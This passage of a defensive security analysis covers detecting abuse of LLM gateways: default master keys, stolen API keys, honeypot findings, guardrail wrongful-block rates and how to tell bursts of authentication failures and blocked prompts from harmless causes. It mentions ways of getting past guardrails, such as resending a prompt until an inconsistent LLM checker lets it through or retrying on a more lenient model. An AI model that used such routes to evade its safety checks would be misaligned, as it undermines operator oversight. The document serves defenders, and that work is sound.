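A gateway that accepts a default key produces no authentication failures when an attacker uses that key. LiteLLM's quickstart guides use "sk-1234" as the master key, which gives full control of the gateway, and some administrators never change it. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers used this key on honeypots that accepted it to ask the model to state its name and nothing else. According to Wiz, knowing which company's model is behind a gateway helps an attacker decide whether to steal the provider's key, use up the owner's quota or move on.

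Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports how common the problem was when Wiz scanned the internet in February 2026.

| Result of the scan | Gateways | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Required no authentication | 191 | 6.2% |
| Required a key but accepted "sk-1234" | 103 | 3.4% |
| Did not accept "sk-1234" | 2,780 | 90.4% |
| Total | 3,074 | 100% |

Someone who sent "sk-1234" once to each of these gateways would have got into 294 of them without causing a failure there. The other 2,780 would each have recorded at most one failure, so no owner would have seen a burst.

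Some of the 294 may have been honeypots, since Wiz itself ran honeypots with the default key, so the share of real organisations with an open gateway could be lower than 9.6%. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found a similar problem in its count of exposed Ollama servers. Censys came to believe that many of the servers hosted at Amazon were honeypots, and excluded every machine that ran more than 45 services, which left about 10,600.

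Software faults can also let a bad key through. Wiz saw attackers use one-character keys against a flaw in the part of LiteLLM that connects to MCP servers. On a vulnerable gateway, that part granted access instead of rejecting the key. Counting 401s would miss these requests because they succeed, but a rule that flags successful requests with very short keys would catch them.

Another flaw affected the code that looks up keys in LiteLLM versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, according to LiteLLM's disclosure. An attacker could put database commands where the key should be, so even a rejected key could do harm, and one such request matters more than forty wrong keys. ThaiCERT's *SQL Injection Vulnerability Found in LiteLLM Exposes Risk of Secret and Key* advises organisations to search old logs for abnormal authorization headers.

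Such a search finds nothing if the log contains only a hash of the key, because the hash of a database command looks like any other hash. Logging the key's length and whether it contains unexpected characters would preserve the clue without exposing working keys.

### Stolen keys work the first time

A thief who has a valid key doesn't need to test a list of keys. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes an experiment with canary credentials, which are real-looking credentials that a defender leaves out so that any use of them reveals a theft. Over six days, thieves used six rented machines on Google's cloud to steal 53 sets of AWS credentials. Within ten seconds of each theft, they tried to use the credentials on the cheapest model on Amazon Bedrock.

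An ordinary working key with permission to use the model would have left one small, successful request in the log, with no burst of failures before it. A detection rule that runs every ten minutes would have been too late to stop that request anyway.

*3,000 Google API Keys Just Got a Lot More Dangerous* (Totten, 2026) reports that Truffle Security found 2,863 live Google API keys on the open internet. Their owners had created many of them for services such as Google Maps, where visitors could see the key. When an owner later enabled Gemini in the same project, the old keys gained access to it too. Anyone who copied one from a web page could authenticate at the first attempt.

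Attackers can steal credentials through the gateway itself. In October 2026, LiteLLM withdrew version 1.107.0 after attackers used its release system to publish a copy containing malware that stole credentials. Wiz also saw intruders read the master key from a running gateway's memory.

To find a stolen key, a team has to look at how it is used after it passes authentication. A new source address is often the earliest clue. If a billing program has always sent its requests from the same two servers, one request from anywhere else deserves attention. New addresses are much less useful as a clue for employees who travel or work from home. An address's reputation is also a weak guide, because thieves rent machines from the same large cloud companies that honest customers use.

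A change in the models that a key requests is another sign that it may have been stolen. A billing program that has used one model for months is unlikely to need 31 in an afternoon. If its key covers only that one model, requests for the others produce authorization failures, which some published rules count. If the key covers every model, those requests succeed, and the team has to count distinct models per key instead. But a thief who tries only one cheap model may happen to pick the one the program already uses, which leaves no change to detect.

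Unusual volume is the hardest of these to hide for someone who wants to resell access or use it heavily. Totten mentions a Google user who normally paid about $180 a month and was charged $82,314 between February 11 and 12, 2026. If the spending was spread evenly over 48 hours, it came to about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, an alert set at $60, ten times the normal daily cost, would have gone off within about two minutes if the system priced each request as it arrived. A thief who spent an extra $3 a day would be much harder to notice.

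Each of these changes also has harmless causes, but the changes rarely all happen at once. Suppose that on an average day, 10 of a gateway's 250 keys are used from a new address and five are used to request a new model, all harmlessly. Separate alerts would produce 15 false alarms a day. If the changes are independent, an alert that requires both would produce one every five days. The real rate would be higher, because a team that moves an application to a new server may well upgrade its model in the same week.

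Detecting a stolen master key requires a different check, because the thief can use it to issue new keys. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administrative functions from 73 addresses between February and June 2026. Some senders tried to create keys or a new administrator account. Most of the traffic carried no key or a default one, so a gateway with a strong master key would have rejected it. If a request to create a key succeeds, the new key has no history to compare with, and the best evidence is the log entry for its creation.

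### What honeypots leave out

The honeypot reports all show that people test default keys on LLM gateways and look for open models. They give much less information about the authentication failures a company would see in its own log.

| Honeypot observation | Volume | Source addresses | Keys | Rejected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise, model probing | 80,469 sessions | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
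| Cohen and Fogel, all campaigns | 35,000 sessions | Not reported | Included placeholders | Not reported |
| Zenity Labs, "hello" requests | About 23,000 requests | 1 | 40 | Not reported |
| Zenity Labs, connection tests | 2,704 requests | 19 | 1 | Not reported |
| Zenity Labs, administrative functions | About 3,900 requests | 73 | Mostly none or defaults | Not reported |

Even if the operators had counted rejections, the totals would depend on how they set up the honeypots. A honeypot that accepts "sk-1234" records a success where a properly configured gateway would record a failure. The volumes also aren't independent evidence of many attackers, because the same address appears in the first two rows.

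Honeypots mostly attract people who scan the whole internet. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* attributes the noisy scans that GreyNoise recorded to an opportunistic attacker who was probably after money. Someone who has stolen a key from a company has no reason to try it on a honeypot elsewhere. A company whose gateway accepts connections only from its own network should see far fewer scanners than a honeypot on the public internet.

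The intent behind a scan is also often unclear. GreyNoise judged that another campaign in its data, which reached 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas, was probably the work of security researchers or bug bounty hunters.

The biggest gap in honeypot data is the absence of legitimate users. A honeypot's log contains no failures from an employee's expired key or a program that someone forgot to update, so it can't show what share of bursts at a real company are attacks. Suppose scanners cause ten bursts a month at a honeypot and ten at a company's gateway. If broken programs cause another two at the company, 83% of its bursts are attacks. If they cause another 90, the share is only 10%, although the honeypot's log would be the same.

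## Harmless causes of both alarms and how to tell them apart

Honeypots can't show which harmless events set off alarms at a real company, but vendors often list such events in notes attached to the detection rules they publish. A team can use these notes to decide which causes to check, but the notes don't include how common each one is.

Elastic lists new model deployments and tests of updated policies as harmless causes of blocked prompts, and its multiple-violations rule also lists overly strict policies. According to AWS re:Post's *Troubleshooting and monitoring Amazon Bedrock Guardrails usage with Amazon CloudWatch*, rising guardrail metrics may mean that a user is trying to get at unauthorized data or that the guardrail itself needs checking.

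According to Splunk, denied model calls can come from permission tests, role changes or automated processes with outdated credentials. Its rule counts only AccessDenied errors, so "outdated" probably means credentials that still work but have lost a permission. Splunk also says that automated processes with badly configured permissions can produce many errors when they repeatedly try to list models. Failed Bedrock calls that look like someone testing a model's token limits may also come from a misconfigured application, which Datadog suspects especially when the errors are numerous, repetitive and from a known account.

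Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt* (2026) covers failed attempts to unlock a model for a whole account. These attempts can fail for harmless reasons. A new employee may not have the right permissions yet, or an automated setup may have run before the step that grants its permissions. Elastic calls the attempts "a high-signal indicator of credential boundary-testing" but rates the rule low severity, which seems right because any incomplete setup can produce the same error.

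### How often guardrails block harmless prompts

How often a guardrail blocks harmless requests affects how far blocks can rise without an attack. In the BELLS-O benchmark, this rate was 0.3% for one detector and 14.4% for another. Two other evaluations show how much the rate also depends on the prompts and on where the guardrail is placed.

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine guardrails on two sets of harmless prompts, the 805 ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval and a sample of 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, whose prompts look harmful but aren't. They gave exact wrongful-block rates only for the worst guardrail on each set. For OR-Bench, they also published scores scaled from 0 for the highest rate to 1 for the lowest. The table converts two of these scores back into rates, assuming the best guardrail blocked almost none of the prompts.

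OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a guardrail in which a language model reads a conversation and gives a confidence score that it contains a jailbreak. OpenAI tested it on 4,000 conversations. Half were jailbreaks, and half were harmless conversations that GPT-4.1 had expanded from single prompts. With equal numbers of each, the wrongful-block rate f follows from the share of attacks caught, t, and the precision:

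f = t·(1 − precision)/precision

When the guardrail caught 90% of the jailbreaks, its precision was 96.8% with GPT-4.1 mini and 99.9% with GPT-4.1.

| Guardrail | Harmless test set | Wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|
| SelfDefend, direct version | OR-Bench | 22.1% |
| WildGuard, reading prompts | OR-Bench | About 12% (calculated) |
| WildGuard, reading responses | OR-Bench | About 2% (calculated) |
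| GradientCuff | AlpacaEval | 8.3% |
| OpenAI's guardrail with GPT-4.1 mini | Synthetic conversations | About 3% (calculated) |
| OpenAI's guardrail with GPT-4.1 | Synthetic conversations | About 0.1% (calculated) |

WildGuard blocked about six times as many harmless exchanges when it checked the prompt instead of the response. This is probably because a harmless prompt can look dangerous without its response. For example, a question about poisons may have an answer that is plainly about first aid. A team that moves its check from responses to prompts could therefore see a large rise in blocks even if its users' behavior hasn't changed.

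The choice of model behind OpenAI's guardrail matters even more. GPT-4.1 mini is the default and takes about half as long as GPT-4.1. On the imaginary gateway with 10,000 requests an hour, switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-4.1 mini for speed would raise wrongful blocks from about 9 an hour to about 300. The real gap may be smaller, since GPT-4.1 was classifying harmless conversations that it had generated.

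### Why blocks rise without an attack

A stricter guardrail is the simplest harmless cause of a spike in blocked requests, and changing one setting can make it stricter. OpenAI suggests starting with a confidence threshold of 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if the guardrail flags too many harmless prompts, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attacks. Changing the threshold changes the block rate even though the model and software version stay the same.

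A new application can increase blocked requests by changing the mix of prompts. If a training course for pharmacists adds 500 harmless requests an hour, and the guardrail blocks them at the same rate that SelfDefend blocked OR-Bench prompts, there will be about 110 extra blocks an hour, more than doubling the gateway's usual 100.

A new language among a chatbot's users can raise or lower the rate of blocked requests. Wang and colleagues found that WildGuard, when used to check prompts, let through 3.3% of jailbreaks from a public collection but 79.7% of those in a Bengali set. The two sets differ in more than language, so language may not explain the whole gap. The researchers didn't measure wrongful blocks by language. A company that opens its chatbot to Bengali speakers could see fewer correct blocks, more wrongful ones, or both.

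An authorized security test produces real attempts to get past the guardrail. If a tester sent WildGuard the 1,000 jailbreaks in that public collection, it would block 967 of them, nearly as many requests as the imaginary gateway normally blocks in ten hours.

The number of extra blocks caused by automatic retries depends on the program's settings. LiteLLM's *Router*, the manual for the component that passes requests to providers, includes an example policy that retries content-policy errors three times and doesn't retry authentication errors. Under that policy, one rejected prompt produces four rejections at the provider, but only if the provider reports the block as an error, as Azure OpenAI does for prompts. AWS returns a block as an ordinary response, which wouldn't normally trigger a retry.

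Conversation history has a similar effect but is easier to overlook. Language models don't remember earlier requests, so a chatbot usually resends the whole conversation with each new message. If the guardrail reads all of it, one flagged message can trigger a block on every later turn. For example, if the third of a user's ten messages trips the filter and stays in the history, the log will show eight blocks, enough to trigger Elastic's "more than five" rules, even though the last seven messages may have been harmless. Rewording the question doesn't help, because the original wording is still in the conversation.

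One blocked message can lead to repeated blocks in the same conversation. AWS says its guardrail checks every message in a request unless the application marks particular parts for checking. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* covers classifiers that stop a response partway through, and warns that continuing without resetting the conversation "will result in continued refusals".

Some tools prevent these repeated blocks. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, overwrites a blocked prompt in the history by default when it uses a Bedrock guardrail, so that follow-up questions don't trigger the same block. One version also has a setting that sends only the latest user message to the guardrail. But such protection can fail when an application runs several checks in a row. Pydantic, which makes a similar kit, notes that the original prompt stays in the history if one check redacts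 it and a later one blocks it.

A guardrail can block a model's refusal. In an example from Strands Agents, a user asks how to make a bomb and the model declines, but the guardrail flags both the question and the reply. Someone looking only at the number of blocked outputs could think the model had started to give dangerous answers.

### Why authentication failures come in bursts

A person who pastes in the wrong key usually stops after a few failures, but a program can repeat the mistake for hours. Key rotation is a common cause of these repeated failures. An administrator issues a new key, updates the programs that use the old one and then revokes it. Any program the administrator forgot keeps sending the old key, and a program that reads its key only at startup does the same until someone restarts it. An expired key causes the same failures without any change that day, because someone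 set the expiry date months earlier.

Suppose 20 worker programs share one key and reach the gateway through one public address. When the key expires, each worker retries every five seconds. Together they produce 240 failures a minute, 40 times the threshold in Metis' rule for rejected keys. LiteLLM's *Error Reference* advises programs not to retry a 401. If the workers followed that advice, there would be 20 failures in total.

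Now suppose someone at another address tests 240 different keys in a minute. A rule that counts failures per address gives the same result for both addresses.

| In one minute | 20 workers with one expired key | One person testing a list |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 240 | 240 |
| Source addresses | 1 | 1 |
| Distinct keys | 1 | 240 |
| Attempts per key | 240 | 1 |
| Error type in LiteLLM | `expired_key` | Mostly `token_not_found_in_db` |

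Counting distinct keys per address separates these two cases, but it can mislead in both directions. A thief who keeps sending one revoked key looks like a broken program. Keys issued to 240 employees on the same day may all expire together, producing 240 distinct bad keys from one office. LiteLLM's error type helps with the expired keys, because all 240 failures would be `expired_key`. It is less useful after a rotation, since a key deleted by an administrator presumably gets the same error type as one that never existed.

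Some gateways accept signed tokens, which are short-lived credentials from a separate identity service. A misconfigured program may fetch a new token after every rejection and so send 240 different credentials a minute, even when there is no attacker. LiteLLM reports a token that fails validation as `auth_error`, so it makes sense to count these failures separately.

LiteLLM also returns a 401 for some requests with valid keys, for example when the caller lacks permission to use a particular document store. A change to those permissions could therefore look like a burst of bad keys to anyone who counts only the status code.

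When many people share an IP address, their ordinary mistakes can add up to enough failed authentications to trigger the alarm. If 2,000 office workers share one address and each fails once in a 40-hour week, the address produces 50 failures an hour. An alarm set at 20 failures an hour would go off all day, while one set at 100 would let someone in that office test about 50 keys an hour unnoticed. Comparing failures with successes helps, because the office also sends thousands of valid requests, while a scanner usually sends none. This comparison works less well for cloud addresses, which unrelated customers may share or use one after another.

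Whatever seems to have caused a burst, the team should check whether any request succeeded with a key the address had never used before. If someone was testing keys, that successful request matters far more than the 240 failures.

### Checking a rise in blocks

A good first step is to count the distinct prompts among the blocked requests. Retries produce identical prompts. When an application resends the conversation history with each new message, the requests differ only at the end, so an analyst has to compare the newest messages as well as the full text. An attacker looking for a wording that works is more likely to send variations of one request.

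This check goes wrong when an application puts every question into the same long template, which makes unrelated questions look like variations. It can also miss an attacker who works through a public list of jailbreaks, because those prompts may have little in common. Identical prompts aren't always harmless either, because if the guardrail is a language model whose verdict varies between runs, resending the same text may eventually get it through.

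Automatic retries can also look like a bypass. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends retrying a refused request on another Claude model, which it says usually gets a response. If the application does this itself, the gateway's log will show a refused prompt and then an identical one that passes. An attacker trying models by hand to find a more lenient one can leave the same pattern, so the order and timing of the requests matter. An unchanged prompt that goes to the configured fallback model within a second or two is probably an automatic retry.

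Next, the team can check how many callers were blocked. On the imaginary gateway with 250 similar keys, about 82 keys have at least one block in a normal hour. If a stricter guardrail doubles the wrongful-block rate, adding 100 blocks, that number rises to about 138. If one attacker adds the 100 blocks instead, it rises by one at most. The total number of blocks is the same in both cases, so the number of affected keys is much more useful for telling them apart.

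However, a spike in blocked requests across many accounts doesn't prove that the guardrail changed. Many people may try a jailbreak on the same afternoon after it becomes popular on social media, and one attacker can use many accounts. If a whole chatbot uses one key, a change that affects all its customers looks like one persistent caller, so it is likely to be mistaken for an attack.

The change log can show whether the rise began just after a new guardrail version, model or application. For Bedrock, AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock Guardrails using CloudWatch metrics* lists a count of requests in which the guardrail intervened, which a team can plot against the times of its changes. But in a busy organisation, a rise will often follow a change by chance. If a team makes five well-spaced changes in an eight-hour day and blames each for any rise in the following hour, it will wrongly dismiss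 as harmless about 63% of the attacks that begin at random times that day. The log may also leave out changes that the provider made to its own filter. Even a change that did cause the rise can expose an attack already under way, if the new filter catches prompts that the old one missed.

A stronger test is to replay a fixed set of harmless prompts through the old and new guardrails. Suppose that out of 2,000 prompts, the old version blocks 20 and the new one blocks 30. The new version blocks 12 that the old one allows, and the old version blocks 2 that the new one allows. If the versions were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time, so the new version is probably stricter.

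The result also shows how much of the rise the new version can explain. Ten more blocks in 2,000 prompts is 0.5%, or about 50 extra blocks an hour on the imaginary gateway. Allowing for chance, the true figure could be from about 12 to 87. If blocks rose by 200 an hour, the new guardrail doesn't explain most of the increase, and the team should look for other causes.

This test can mislead if all the prompts come from old traffic that the guardrail allowed, because the old version will have blocked none of them and almost any new version will look stricter. The team needs to include harmless prompts that the old version blocked, in about the proportion in which they occurred. An old set may also contain nothing like the prompts of an application that started last week. With only 200 prompts, the expected difference in this example would be one block, which is too small to show anything.

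Strands Agents publishes code for a similar test on live traffic. It records what a chosen version of a Bedrock guardrail would have blocked, but doesn't block anything. Running the new version this way for a week before enforcing it would let a team predict the rise in blocks. The test wouldn't show how users respond to being blocked, such as how often they reword a question and try again.

### Matching the response to the cost of a mistake

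These checks rarely give certainty, so a team has to choose a response that it can afford to get wrong.

| Response | Cost if the cause was harmless | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Storage, and some loss of privacy | Everything |
| Alert an analyst | A few minutes of work | Continue until someone acts |
| Slow down | Delays for the affected caller | Continue at a lower rate |
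| Require new credentials | Updates to every program that uses the key | Use another key or account |
| Suspend | No service for anyone who uses the key or address | Use another key or account |

Recording every event takes few resources and makes the later responses more accurate. Elastic advises analysts to examine the account's prompts and responses from the past 24 hours and its other alerts from the past 48, which they can do only if the gateway kept them. It also suggests checking whether a human user was active at a normal time of day. The time of day is weak evidence for a company with staff in several time zones, and useless for programs that run overnight.

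Exempting known harmless activity reduces alerts. Elastic allows this for specific users or roles that keep triggering its model-access rule during setup. A permanent exemption is risky, though, because someone who steals a tester's key could probe the guardrail without raising an alert. An exemption that covers one account and ends with the test is safer.

Slowing a caller down is often the best first automatic response. Suppose the gateway makes a caller wait 30 seconds after one block and doubles the wait after each further block. The sixth block can't come until 15.5 minutes after the first, and the caller must then wait another 16 minutes before a seventh attempt. A rule that runs every ten minutes and needs six blocks to raise an alert would do so before that attempt. Without the delay, an attacker who sends a prompt every 30 seconds could make up to 20 attempts between runs.

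An honest user who triggers one wrongful block waits half a minute. The delays would be much longer for someone whose chatbot keeps resending a flagged message, so the application should remove flagged messages from its conversation history before the team turns the delays on. For failed authentications, the gateway can limit only the rejected requests from an address, so colleagues with valid keys are unaffected.

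Requiring new credentials makes sense when the evidence points to a stolen key. But it causes the same burst of failures as a rotation, because every program still using the old key starts to fail. Letting both keys work for a while would prevent this but give the thief more time to use the stolen key.

### Whether to suspend automatically

The argument for automatic suspension is speed. The thieves in hrbrmstr's experiment used stolen credentials within ten seconds, and the Google customer whose bill Totten described was losing about $1,700 an hour. At that rate, waiting eight hours for an analyst to start work would cost $13,600. Elastic also recommends disabling or limiting an account, but as part of an investigation an analyst has already begun.

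Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss that suspension would prevent, and C the cost of the interruption to legitimate users, who lose service whether the alarm is real or not. Suspension is worthwhile if

p·L > C

Suppose a key belongs to one developer, an interruption costs $100, and an analyst could look at the alert within an hour. With L at $1,700, suspending the key makes sense if the chance of a real attack is above about 6%. The "at least three blocks" alarm has a precision of only 0.5%, well below that threshold. The chance is probably above the threshold when a billing program's key suddenly appears at a new address and requests 31 models.

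If the key instead belongs to a chatbot with 5,000 customers and an hour of downtime costs $10,000, suspending the key would cost more than it saves, even if the team were certain of the attack. But if a stolen master key could expose $1 million worth of data and credit, the same interruption would be justified when the probability of an attack is just over 1%.

Automatically suspending a shared key also lets an attacker cut off other users. If six blocks suspend the key, any customer can shut down the chatbot for everyone by typing six forbidden prompts. Alvarez's medical students lost service in a similar way when Microsoft blocked their platform's whole resource. Suspending an address has the same problem, since the 20 workers with an expired key could lock out an office of 2,000 people, and the suspension wouldn't fix the key.

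Even when a key has only one owner, the number of blocked requests is a poor trigger. With five high-rate keys on the imaginary gateway, the "more than five" alarm goes off about 107 times on harmless users for each real attack. Automatic suspension would mostly lock out the same five people for doing their ordinary work.

For a shared key, it is better to act against only the customer who caused the blocks. The gateway can do this if the application passes a reliable identifier for each customer. If it doesn't, the gateway can report each block to the application, which can identify the logged-in customer and suspend them without interrupting the other 4,999.
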